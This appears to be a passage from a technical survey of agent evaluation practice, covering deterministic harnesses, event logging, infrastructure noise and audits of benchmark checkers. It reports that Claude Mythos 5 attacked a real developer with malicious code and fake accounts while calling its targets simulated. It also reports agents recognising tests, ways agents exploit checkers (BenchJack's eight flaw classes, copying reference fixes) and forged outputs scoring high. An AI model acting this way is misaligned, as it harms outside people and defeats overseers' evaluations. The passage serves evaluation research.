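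The most detailed evidence comes from a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software developer who was not involved in the exercise. The model submitted malicious code to the developer's project and created fake accounts to press for the code's approval. In its reasoning, it described the people it was targeting as simulated "personas".

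Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether that belief explained the attack. They returned to the moment before the agent submitted the code and edited the summary that replaces the record of its earlier work when that record grows too long. They inserted up to 16 statements indicating that the developer was real and unconnected with the exercise. They then either let the agent continue, with simulated tools, or asked it about the situation. After about four insertions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 runs in 25.

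So the agent's answers followed the evidence, but its behavior hardly did. When asked whether the developer was real, Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for doubting it. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers keep such files in their projects. In 12%, it treated the year 2026 as a sign of simulation, although that was the actual year. Every invalid reason the researchers cataloged favored the conclusion that let the task continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded it, though they have no direct evidence about the training.

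The Institute then built 100 simulated exercises for eight models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Three later Claude models did so in at most 1% of runs, but they were much more likely to suspect that they were being tested for alignment (whether they act as their developers intend). Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models behave better or are better at recognizing the test.

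GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs and correctly stated in 89% that its tool results were fabricated. In the scenarios that most often provoked attacks, adding one line that put anything not listed out of scope cut completed attempts from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Unclear rules may therefore explain many of the attacks, although an agent that thinks it is playing a game could also follow the game's rules more closely. Souly and colleagues argue that the attacks count as failures either way, because they broke the instructions even if nobody involved was real.

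### What an agent's reasoning reveals about awareness

The Institute could hardly have analyzed its incident without reading the agent's reasoning, which shows when an agent mentions a test. These mentions give a lower limit on awareness. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of the simulated exercises, but when researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat prompted recognition as closer to an upper limit, since the question may suggest a test to an agent that hadn't thought of one while working.

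Some models also return no reasoning, or only a summary. Habdank could not measure awareness in GPT-5.6, and so could not tell whether awareness contributed to GPT-6's far greater resistance to the attack. A zero in a table of awareness rates may therefore mean only that there was no reasoning to read.

An agent's stated belief that its environment is simulated may also be an excuse. GPT-6 Astra sometimes called the same target both real and simulated within one episode, and attacked it anyway. Agents also make such statements when nothing is simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a rate of 0.76% in OpenAI's internal use of its models. As in the Anthropic incidents, an overseer therefore can't assume that such a statement is sincere or correct.

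Some researchers discard runs in which the agent seems to suspect a test. For *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), model judges checked every environment for cues that could reveal the test. Another judge read the agent's private reasoning in each run and removed runs where it mentioned an evaluation. The researchers acknowledge that this filter would miss agents that recognized the test without saying so. Filtering also changes the sample, since the remaining runs may differ from the discarded ones in other ways.

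Researchers can learn more from interventions than from keyword searches. Editing the evidence, as the Institute did with Mythos 5, tests whether an agent's behavior depends on what it has reason to believe. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also alter its suspicion directly. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a third party's notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company found internal signs of awareness of being tested in about 29% of audit scenarios. Suppressing activity linked to awareness and monitoring made the model cooperate more with human misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Even then, it misbehaved less than the unaltered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

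## Resetting the environment, making it repeatable and logging its state

Rerunning an episode with edited evidence, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Mythos 5, shows the effect of the edit only if nothing else changes between the runs. Ordinary software often changes between runs because it reads the clock, draws random numbers, downloads updates and finishes work in the background. An environment is *deterministic* if the same actions from the same starting point always lead to the same state.

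### One episode, step by step

*CFAgentBench* (Srivastava, 2026) imitates the software of a construction company's finance department with 35 mock applications, including accounting systems, payroll, email and bank portals. It has 1,014 task specifications, 40 of which are covered by its main runnable suite. One specification concerns a $101,700 change to a building job. The agent must work out whether the client is paying for the change, which raises the value of the contract, or it affects only the company's internal budget. It must then enter the change in the accounting system and leave it pending for a manager.

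The *harness*, the program that runs the test, handles a task like this in a fixed order:

1. It starts only the applications that the task needs, here an accounting system and a project-management platform.
2. It loads the *seed data*, meaning the fictional company's jobs, suppliers and accounts, and gives every application the same date and time.
3. It saves a *snapshot*, a complete copy of everything the applications have stored.
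4. It gives the agent the task and the applications' tools, and lets it work until it stops or runs out of steps.
5. It saves a second snapshot.
6. It compares the two snapshots. The result is the *state difference*, a list of everything that changed.

For the building job, the correct state difference is one new record for job 3100, with the right amount, no increase in the contract value and the status "pending". The harness builds a new environment for every attempt, so nothing left over from an earlier attempt can affect the result.

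All 35 applications support the same six operations: load the starting data, offer tools, save a snapshot, restore one, compare two, and list the agent's attempts to move money. Restoring a snapshot must bring back exactly the saved state. Loading the same data twice must produce byte-identical snapshots, and an automated test checks this for each application. To pass, an application has to write its records in a fixed order, because two databases with the same contents could otherwise produce different files.

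### Why two runs differ

| Source of variation | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | An order is inside the returns window on Monday and outside it on Friday | Supply a fixed date and time |
| Random numbers | The shop lists its products in a different order | Start the random number generator from the same value, called a seed |
| Generated identifiers | The same refund gets a new number in each run | Compute the number from the refund's own details |
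| Network calls | A website changes its prices or stops responding | Store copies, or record the replies and replay them |
| Background processes | The harness saves the state before the application has finished writing | Wait for the application to settle |
| Test order | One software test leaves data behind that makes the next one fail | Shuffle the order and drop tasks whose results change |
| Hardware limits | The machine stops a program that briefly uses too much memory | Allow some headroom and report the limits |

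Identifiers assigned by an ordinary counter can make two correct final states differ in a plain comparison. A refund might be number 1041 in one run and 1042 in another because the agent in the second run first created a draft and deleted it. CFAgentBench instead computes identifiers from the details that already identify a record, using a *hash*, a function that turns any input into a short code and always gives the same code for the same input.

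Srivastava also replayed a correct sequence of actions five times for each of the 40 tasks, and every replay passed. A dummy agent that did nothing failed all 40. The replays show that the tasks are solvable and the environment is repeatable, and the dummy agent's failures show that no task passes by default. But these checks cover only applications written for the benchmark, where the developer can control every use of the clock. Srivastava plans a version with real accounting software but has not built it yet.

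Real software projects are harder to control because other people wrote the code and the tests. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, train coding agents by returning to a point in the middle of an episode, trying a different action and comparing the two results. The comparison is fair only if the restored environment behaves as the original did. To remove unreliable tasks, the researchers ran each task's known correct solution three times in separate sandboxes, with different random seeds and test orders, and kept the task only if all three results were identical. This removed 6.8% of the tasks in the SWE-Gym collection and 9.4% of those in SWE-rebench. Most of the 166 rejected SWE-Gym tasks had tests that depended on the order in which Python lists a set, on Python's randomized hashing or on the machine's time zone.

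Three reruns will fairly often catch a test that fails half the time, but they will usually miss one that fails at random in one run out of ten, because there is a 73% chance that all three runs agree. The filter also reruns only the correct solution, so it can miss variation that appears only when an agent's faulty patch makes the program follow a different execution path.

To make network calls repeatable, Li and colleagues keep a frozen copy of every software package at the version it had when they admitted the task. They also record all web requests and replies while the correct solution runs, then replay the replies during training. If a later request has no recorded match, they treat it as a task error and exclude the task. Some variation remained, mainly in tests that depend on the order in which the file system lists files.

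Another option is to drop tasks that need the internet. For *cua-speedrun*, a benchmark of how fast agents operate a computer, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) had three people independently check all 369 OSWorld tasks for dependence on live public services. They kept the 295 tasks that all three reviewers approved and dropped the 67 that all three rejected and the seven on which they disagreed.

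Background processes make it hard to know when to record the environment's state. Typical desktop environments wait about two seconds after each action before they take a screenshot. Aggarwal and colleagues built one that returns a screenshot within 2 to 28 milliseconds, which was sometimes too early. After the agent opened a "Save As" dialog, the dialog was missing from the first screenshot but appeared in a second one taken 5.8 seconds later, with no action in between. Database snapshots can also be taken too early. If the harness copies the database while the shop is still processing a refund, the copy won't contain the refund record and a successful episode will look like a failure.

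Some tasks are about timing itself. *DDBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 60 real bugs from distributed systems, where a fault may appear only if a timeout fires before a reply arrives. An AI agent revised each task's hidden test until the test reliably failed the faulty code and passed a correct repair. The researchers dropped any case that was still unstable after five rounds. This makes the outcomes dependable, but the dropped bugs were probably the ones most sensitive to timing.

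A deterministic environment can also be wrong in the same way every time, which is why *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) separates consistency from correctness. If a replica's refund tool always returned "success" without writing a record, two builds would still match byte for byte, but replaying a correct solution would expose the fault because the expected refund would be missing. Some applications in CFAgentBench deliberately hold conflicting data, as real ones do. The developer lists each intended conflict next to the tasks that need it, and any conflict not on the list counts as a bug.

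### What to log and where to keep it

Comparing snapshots from the start and end of an episode doesn't show the steps in between. Suppose the support agent refunds the wrong order, notices the mistake and reverses it. The last snapshot may look as if the refund never happened, even though a real payment company sent the customer two confusing emails. To recover these steps, researchers need an *event log*, which records each action and its result in order and never overwrites an earlier entry.

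An event log also records attempts that change nothing. In CFAgentBench, the tools for releasing payments, signing documents and filing tax forms don't carry out these actions. They check the request, add a log entry marked as not executed, and return a message that the request is waiting for human approval. An agent that correctly prepares a payment and an agent that never tries may leave the same bank balance, so the harness needs the log to tell them apart.

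If a log lists only clicks and keystrokes, researchers have to infer that the agent put a product in the cart. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with ten deterministic websites, each built around an explicit model of its state, such as the current page, the filters in use and the product details on display. When the agent clicks something, the site updates the state in the model and draws the page from it. The agent sees only the page, but the environment records each state and each meaningful step, such as opening an item or submitting a search, so researchers don't have to reconstruct anything from screenshots.

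Such a log can show differences between agents with similar success rates. On the benchmark's 1,800 tasks, two small agents, UI-TARS-1.5 and GUI-Owl-1.5, succeeded 37.1% and 34.4% of the time. UI-TARS found the right item more often (49.2% against 43.3%), but after finding it, completed the task less often (73.9% against 78.6%). The log also records which details the site had shown, so a researcher could check whether an agent ever saw the price it reported. The drawback is that someone has to write each site around its model, and existing software rarely has one.

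The recorder has to be somewhere the agent can't write to. If the log is a file on a machine where the agent has a terminal, the agent can alter it on purpose or delete it while clearing temporary files. Success checkers that share a machine with the agent have a similar weakness.

Aggarwal and colleagues run the agent and the environment in separate sandboxes. The agent's sandbox contains the program that calls the model and, for some agents, a terminal and files. The environment's sandbox contains the desktop, the applications and the task's starting data. The agent can interact with the environment only by requesting actions and screenshots. The code that prepares the task and checks the result does not depend on the agent's code, and the environment does its own timing. The researchers chose this design partly so that one agent could run on several benchmarks and everyone's timings would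 be comparable, but it also keeps the agent's terminal away from the record.

Even with two sandboxes, a recorder inside the desktop would be exposed, because an agent that controls the desktop may be able to open a terminal there too. It is safer to log requests as they pass between the sandboxes and to copy the virtual machine's disk from outside.

### Infrastructure faults that look like failures

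An agent can choose every action correctly and still fail because the software that carries out those actions is faulty. Aggarwal and colleagues tested for this with a small application that records the keys and clicks it receives. They sent it 94 kinds of input through a commonly used control method, and 11 arrived wrong. For instance, "<" became ">", and accented letters disappeared. Some harnesses also garbled the model's instructions, including one for Google's Gemini models that scrolled up when the model's instruction was to scroll down. Someone who saw only the screenshots would blame the agent, so a useful log contains both the input the agent specified and the input the application received.

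Srivastava found a similar fault in an early version of CFAgentBench. The harness offered all its tools through a single general command. One model adapted to this, while another called the tools by their own names and scored close to zero. That model no longer scored so low when the harness accepted the names directly.

A task can fail to start. For a study of automated judges, *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drew 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks based on real software projects. Each task needs its own *container image*, a packaged copy of the project and everything it requires. The researchers used only images already stored locally. They treated any image that would not load as an infrastructure failure and removed its task, which left 39 tasks.

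Counting the other 61 as failures would have been badly misleading. An agent that solved 24 of the 39 usable tasks, or 62%, would have scored only 24%. Removing the missing tasks is better, but with 39 tasks the true success rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 75%. The remaining tasks may also not be typical, for example if larger projects have images that are harder to load. Shi and colleagues list the reduced sample as a limitation. Well-funded laboratories have this problem too. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, infrastructure trouble led OpenAI to test o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a related benchmark.

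Memory limits cause less obvious failures. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* examines Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Each task has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system guaranteed a task that amount but killed its container as soon as it used more, so a brief spike in memory could end an episode. Anthropic ran the same Claude model under six settings, from this strict one to no limit, and the share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

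Raising resources to three times the recommended amount cut infrastructure errors to 2.1%, but success rates stayed within the range of chance variation because most of the episodes that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, success rose by almost 4 percentage points while errors fell by only 1.6. The extra memory let the agent use approaches that had been impossible before, such as installing large packages. Overall, the agent scored 6 points higher with no resource limit than with the strict limit. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where giving the agent five times the memory added 1.54 points.

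The results make it harder to say which crashes were the agent's fault. On one statistics task with strict memory limits, some models run out of memory because they install a large set of data-science tools before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and finish. The crash is partly a result of the agent's choice, so treating it as an infrastructure fault would excuse a real weakness. But the same approach works on a bigger machine, and counting the crash as a failure would penalize it. The researchers can at least log the crash and its cause, and score the episodes both ways.

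Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed resources and the kill limit separately, far enough apart to absorb spikes but not so far that scores rise noticeably. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, that meant a limit of three times the recommended resources. The company also suggests being skeptical of score gaps of less than 3 points between models unless the test setups match. It has noticed that scores seem to vary with the time of day, perhaps because its servers respond more slowly when busy, but it has not measured this.

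The maintainers of Terminal-Bench (2026) later changed 28 tasks for version 2.1, and pass rates rose most where earlier failures had come from changes in outside software, mismatched resources or badly specified instructions. For version 4.0, they followed Anthropic's method of first running the tasks with ample resources and then choosing limits that don't affect the scores. They also allowed eight hours for every task. Agents now hit fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0, and most remaining errors come from models refusing a task or exceeding their maximum output length.

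Their version numbers now show how much of an old result is still valid. The first number changes when the tasks or the environment change, and the agents must then run again. The second changes when only the checker changes, so users can regrade the episodes they have. A change in the third does not affect old results. Regrading requires the saved final states, or enough of the record to rebuild them.

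### Repeatable environments, variable agents

Even a repeatable environment does not make the agent repeatable. The correct solutions passed all five replays of every CFAgentBench task, but the models did not succeed every time. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best model on single attempts, succeeded in 67% of attempts but solved only 38% of the tasks all five times. If every attempt had the same independent 67% chance of success, it would have solved about 14% of the tasks five times in a row. The model must therefore have been more reliable on some tasks than on others.

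Srivastava ran the models at *temperature* 0, where a model always picks its most likely next word and should in principle give the same output each time. Srivastava attributes the variation to the hosting company's servers, which process many users' requests together. This can introduce tiny rounding differences that lead the model to make a different tool call. The explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require repeating the experiment on a dedicated machine, which Srivastava leaves for later.

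Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found the same variation in software tasks at a much larger scale. They collected 60,000 episodes on SWE-bench Verified from three models. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0. A reported improvement of 2 or 3 points could therefore be noise.

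Some agents score more consistently. Aggarwal and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 OSWorld tasks, and it received the same score every time on 48 of them. Many of these tasks may be easy for it, since it fully solved 42 in all five runs. Its actions still varied between runs. When cleaning up film titles in a spreadsheet, it succeeded every time but took 7, 6, 5, 6 and 2 batches of actions. In the shortest run, it filled the whole column with one formula, while in the longest it entered separate formulas for successive rows.

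Variation between an agent's runs can help in studies of overseers. Ten runs on the same refund request, from the same starting state, may include both successes and failures, so an overseer can't tell them apart by the difficulty of the request. But the variation also means that researchers can't recover a particular episode by running the agent again. They have to replay its recorded actions, which rebuilds every intermediate state if the environment is deterministic. They can then show an overseer a state that nobody saved, such as the payments database just after the agent's third tool call.

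Returning a non-deterministic environment to an earlier point in an episode requires a snapshot from the original run. Saving and restoring snapshots takes time. In Li and colleagues' training runs, restoring environments to earlier points took 36 of the 71 seconds that their method added to each batch of 64 episodes.

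## Automated success checks and what audits of them found

Researchers who have saved an episode's final state can grade it again at any time, but the grade is only as reliable as the checker, the program that assigns it. Since 2025, several groups have audited checkers task by task and found that they accept failed work and reject good work, sometimes often enough to change which agent scores higher. In an oversight experiment, a checker's mistake also counts against any overseer who judged the episode correctly.

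### Four ways to check a refund

Suppose a customer asks the support agent to refund a 54-dollar kettle and tell them the refund amount. A successful episode leaves one new refund record for 54 dollars in the database, and the agent's reply gives that amount.

The simplest checker compares the agent's last message with a stored answer, such as "54" for a 54-dollar refund, without checking whether the refund exists. It usually ignores capitalization and extra spaces. Under *exact matching*, the whole message must equal the stored answer, so the checker rejects "You'll get 54 dollars" even though the amount is right. Under *substring matching*, the answer only has to appear somewhere in the message. This allows for longer replies, but it also accepts "I can't refund the 54 dollars", a reply that lists every price in the shop, or one that mentions order 8541.

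WebArena checks 176 tasks with substring matching and only 45 with the stricter exact matching, according to *Surfer 2* (2025), a report on a computer-using agent. The agent's developers also reviewed the tasks by hand and corrected labels in 71 of them, about 9% of the benchmark. Cleaning up the text before comparing it prevents some false rejections. The checkers in *TimeWarp* (2026), another benchmark for web agents, ignore accents, letter case and stray punctuation. If a checker crashes, it reports an error instead of marking the task as failed.

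A checker can instead compare the final database with the one that a correct agent would leave behind, as τ-bench does. Because everything has to match, this catches errors such as a duplicate refund or an altered address, but it can also reject a valid result that the annotator did not foresee. It also passes an agent that does nothing when the correct final state is the same as the starting state. If a customer asks to return a kettle after the returns window has closed, a good agent looks up the order, reads the policy and refuses. This leaves the database unchanged, as does quitting immediately.

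Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that a do-nothing agent passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks. If an overseer correctly rejected one of the do-nothing agent's passing episodes, τ-bench's labels would count the verdict as an error.

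Storing a complete correct state is impractical for a desktop or a large software project, so many environments run queries or tests on the final state instead. For the kettle, a query could check whether the order has a refund record for 54 dollars. An agent that also refunded the customer's toaster would still pass, because the query doesn't check the toaster. Zhu and colleagues note that WebArena and OSWorld check only the parts of the state that the task concerns, so they miss damage elsewhere.

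Tests for programming tasks can cover too few cases. One SWE-bench task involves a bug in how a plotting library handled missing values. The test covered only data in which both columns had missing values, and an incorrect patch passed it. Earlier work that Zhu and colleagues cite found that incorrect patches could pass the tests for about 5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Correcting this changed 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions.

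The fourth kind of checker is a language model that receives the task, the reference answer and the agent's reply, and judges whether the reply matches the reference. It can accept wording no one planned for, such as "fifty-four dollars", but it can also miss plain mistakes. In one WebArena task, the agent has to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the grader accepted it. The grader also accepted empty replies to tasks whose correct answer was "N/A".

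### What the Agentic Benchmark Checklist found

Zhu and colleagues collected 17 agent benchmarks, mostly ones that large AI developers had used between January 2024 and March 2025, and examined ten in detail. They scored each of the ten against a yes-or-no checklist, then ran experiments to measure the effects of the flaws they found. Some items concern *task validity*, meaning that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability under test. Others concern *outcome validity*, meaning that the checker's result matches what happened. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, and seven had flaws in outcome validity. The table also includes CVE-Bench, which the researchers used as a case study in repairing a benchmark.

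| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on success rates |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An unchanged database counts as success | A do-nothing agent passes 38% |
| WebArena | Loose substring matching and an unreliable grader | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the numbers but not the size or memory layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on web software) | The checker looks for a trace of an attack instead of its effect | About 33 points too high |
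| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can change the tests | An agent can score 100% without doing any task |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | The checker looks for page elements that websites have since removed, which breaks 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |

The OSWorld result shows that checkers become outdated when the websites they read change. XLANG, the group that maintains OSWorld, later listed more cases, including a speed-test site that had removed the export feature a task depended on.

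The size of a benchmark's error is hard to guess from its checklist score. The project's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, gives SWE-Lancer 61 out of 100 and WebArena 45. However, an agent could get full marks on SWE-Lancer without doing the work, while the measured error on WebArena was about 5 points at most. The checklist weights every item equally, so it is better for finding faults than for ranking benchmarks.

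One of its items is whether a benchmark reports the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. Nine of the ten benchmarks did not. The test takes little effort and would have exposed τ-bench's problem before anyone used the airline scores.

### Repairing WebArena

*WebArena Verified* keeps WebArena's websites and rebuilds its checks. The developers audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions, corrected checks that didn't fit the task, and replaced substring matching with comparisons suited to each type of answer. Agents must now reply in a fixed format. According to ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation, an agent has to state what kind of operation it performed and, if the task is impossible, choose a specific code such as "not found" or "permission denied". An agent that quits therefore no longer gets the same result as one that checked and refused. On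 the one baseline agent the developers tested, the changes reduced false negatives by about 11%.

According to ServiceNow's release notes, the new version uses recorded network traffic to check tasks that change something on a site, whereas the old one inspected web pages. The traffic shows what the agent asked the shop to do and how the shop replied, but not what the shop then stored. If a payment system can drop a refund after confirming it, as in the missing-refund example, the experimenter still needs to query the database.

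Repairs also create new versions of a benchmark, and a score means little without the version number. The hard subset of ServiceNow's *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark* had 137 tasks when first described and has 258 in the current release. *Web$hell* (2026) reports results on 789 of WebArena's 812 tasks because its researchers could not download the Wikipedia data that the other 23 need. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found a recurring problem they call grader opacity, in which a paper describes its grader without saying which version produced the scores.

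The original checks are still in use. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, ran GPT-5.5 on a 165-task subset of WebArena under four settings. The agent was allowed either 15 or 25 actions, with or without written guidance on how to approach the task. Reviewers then examined every episode that the checker had marked as a failure. They gave the most weight to the environment state and task records, followed by screenshots, the results of individual actions and the final answer. The agent's own notes ranked last and could not override the other evidence. The reviewers changed a verdict only if the evidence showed that the agent had met the requirements.

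The audits overturned 9 to 14 failures in each setting, which raised the success rate by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. After correction, these episodes made up 16% to 25% of the successes in each setting. The most common causes of the errors were correct answers in the wrong format, changes the checker missed, and agents that reached the right result but ended the episode in a way the checker did not accept.

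The checker's errors also made a higher action limit look more harmful than it was. Without the written guidance, raising the limit from 15 to 25 actions appeared to reduce successes from 49 to 43, but after review the counts were 58 and 57.

Because the reviewers examined only failures, their corrections could only raise the scores. The same kind of one-sided review inflated Browser Use's result on WebVoyager. WebArena's substring matching probably also accepted some bad answers, which remain in the corrected totals. The study therefore measures only how often the checker rejects good work.

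### Checkers that an agent can fool

The errors so far arise without any attempt to deceive the checker. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, looked for flaws that would let an agent get a high score on purpose without doing the task. They reviewed known cases and sorted the causes into eight classes:

- The agent and the checker are not properly separated.
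- The agent can reach the reference answers.
- The checker runs code that the agent controls.
- Text in the agent's output can influence a model that grades it.
- String matching is too loose.
- The checking logic has gaps, so an easier property than the intended one earns full marks.
- The checker trusts data that the agent could have altered.
- The agent has more permissions than the task needs.

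The researchers built BenchJack, which uses a coding agent to audit benchmarks. It maps how a benchmark runs and where the checker handles data controlled by the agent under test, scans for the eight classes of flaw, and tries to build a working demonstration. The demonstration must run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to the agent under test. Across ten popular benchmarks, BenchJack reported 219 flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving any tasks.

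Repairs held up only on some benchmarks. A second coding agent patched each benchmark, which stopped almost all of the original exploits from working. But when BenchJack audited the patched versions, it found new exploits, and the patches had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. These four (WebArena, OSWorld, AgentBench and SWE-bench Pro) already had better isolation and more predictable scoring. Repeated auditing and patching reduced their share of hackable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%, and WebArena and OSWorld reached zero within three rounds. The other benchmarks need a redesign, for example those that run the agent and the checker in the same process.

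A result of zero means only that BenchJack found no more exploits. BenchJack and the patching agent both ran on Claude Code, so they may have missed the same ones. The figure also doesn't cover ordinary mistakes. WebArena could score zero and still reject a correct answer because of its format, and stricter patches could make such rejections more common. Agents don't necessarily hack a hackable task, but some do. Wang, Li and colleagues cite the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, which copied the reference fix for about a quarter of the SWE-bench tasks it got right.

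In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) tested the checker in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, by giving it forged work. In ComtradeBench, an agent collects trade records from a mock data service that sometimes fails or returns duplicates, cleans the records and submits them with a summary and a log. The original checker examined the submission's format and the agent's summary, for instance by comparing the number of records with the number the agent said it had submitted.

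This scorer graded the agent's reporting rather than the accuracy of its records. The researchers gave it three submissions. The correct records scored 0.987, and so did a set of invented records with a consistent summary. An empty file with a tidy summary and log scored 0.648. When the researchers then paired the correct records with a summary that contradicted them, the score fell by 0.398.

They could repair the check because a program generates the trade records from a seed, so the correct set for each task is known exactly. The new score measures the overlap between the submitted records and the true ones, and it gives the invented set zero. The original harness had also done most of the hard steps itself, including retrying failed requests and removing duplicates, so a second change made the models do these steps. With both changes, eight models that had been indistinguishable ranged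 from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two older open models. Neither change alone separated the models.

Zhang and colleagues also checked τ-bench's scorer and classified it as outcome-based. An outcome-based scorer can still pass an agent that does nothing.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, and kept 500. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the set. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision.

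OpenAI selected 138 coding problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests demanded implementation details that the task never mentioned. One test imports a function by name, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task had not requested. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

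These 138 problems are not typical, because OpenAI chose ones that a strong model struggled with, and faulty tests are one reason a model might struggle. The 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set. The share for the full set could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems.

OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen the answers. SWE-bench draws on public code, and all the frontier models OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some problems. Remembering the original fix also lets a model pass tests that require details missing from the task description, which a model solving the problem from scratch would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The research group Epoch AI now marks the benchmark as "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

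OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Investigating agents, whose findings a researcher reviewed, confirmed 200 of these (27.4% of all tasks). Engineers, five per task, marked 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

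This probably misses some bad tasks, because nobody reviewed the 445 that the filter passed. A commenter on the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited the whole set and judged 15–24% of tasks unsolvable, but that category excludes tasks whose tests accept incomplete work. OpenAI's engineers chose insufficient tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, more often than any other problem.

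Broken tasks raise scores as well as lower them. The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 72.6%, so at least 7.7 points came from broken tasks. By the engineers' count of broken tasks, the figure is at least 14 points.

### How common are faulty tasks?

These audits concentrated on famous benchmarks, but *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) covered 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Its system, Auto Benchmark Audit, has a model read a task's instructions, environment and tests and report each problem along with the file that shows it. The system found a major issue, meaning one serious enough to make a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of the tasks. The share was 20.6% for tasks in which agents use tools, 13.2% for mathematics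 and 42.2% for safety and alignment tests. Some of these issues are unclear instructions or missing software rather than faults in the checker.

The researchers compared the system's findings with 21 issues that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had fixed independently. The system found 14 of these issues, or 17 counting partial matches. Of its 24 findings, 14 closely matched a fix. The others could still be correct, since the maintainers may have missed problems. The researchers therefore checked by hand 11 findings on tasks that the repair did not cover, and fully confirmed 8.

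In this test, the auditor could also read records of past agent runs, which it did not have for the large survey. The survey's findings may therefore be less accurate, and the 25.7% is better read as the share of tasks to inspect than as a measured defect rate.

### What a faulty checker does to an oversight experiment

Oversight experiments often use the checker's verdict as the true outcome. If the checker is sometimes wrong, the experiment measures how often the overseer agrees with the checker, which can be higher or lower than the overseer's accuracy.

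Let $a$ be the overseer's accuracy against what really happened, and $e$ the share of episodes on which the checker is wrong. Assume for now that the two make their errors independently. Each verdict is either success or failure, so the overseer and the checker agree when both are right, which happens with probability $a(1-e)$, and also when both are wrong, with probability $(1-a)e$:

$$\text{agreement} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

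If an overseer is right 95% of the time and the checker errs 10% of the time, the experiment would report the overseer's accuracy as 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86, or 86%. A perfect overseer would score 90%. Differences between overseers also shrink. Two with true accuracies of 95% and 85% would score 86% and 78%, and researchers would need roughly 50% more episodes to detect the gap.

When a checker errs mostly in one direction, it can distort an overseer's measured error rate in a way that overall agreement hides. Suppose 120 of 200 episodes truly succeeded, and the overseer judges 95% of the successes and 95% of the failures correctly. Its actual false positive rate is 4 out of 80, or 5%. If the checker wrongly rejects a tenth of the successes, these 12 false negatives are counted with the 80 failures. The overseer accepts about 11 of them, so its measured false positive rate rises to 15 out of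 92, or 16%. If the checker rejected a quarter of the successes, as in the worst of Gan and colleagues' settings, the measured rate would be about 30%.

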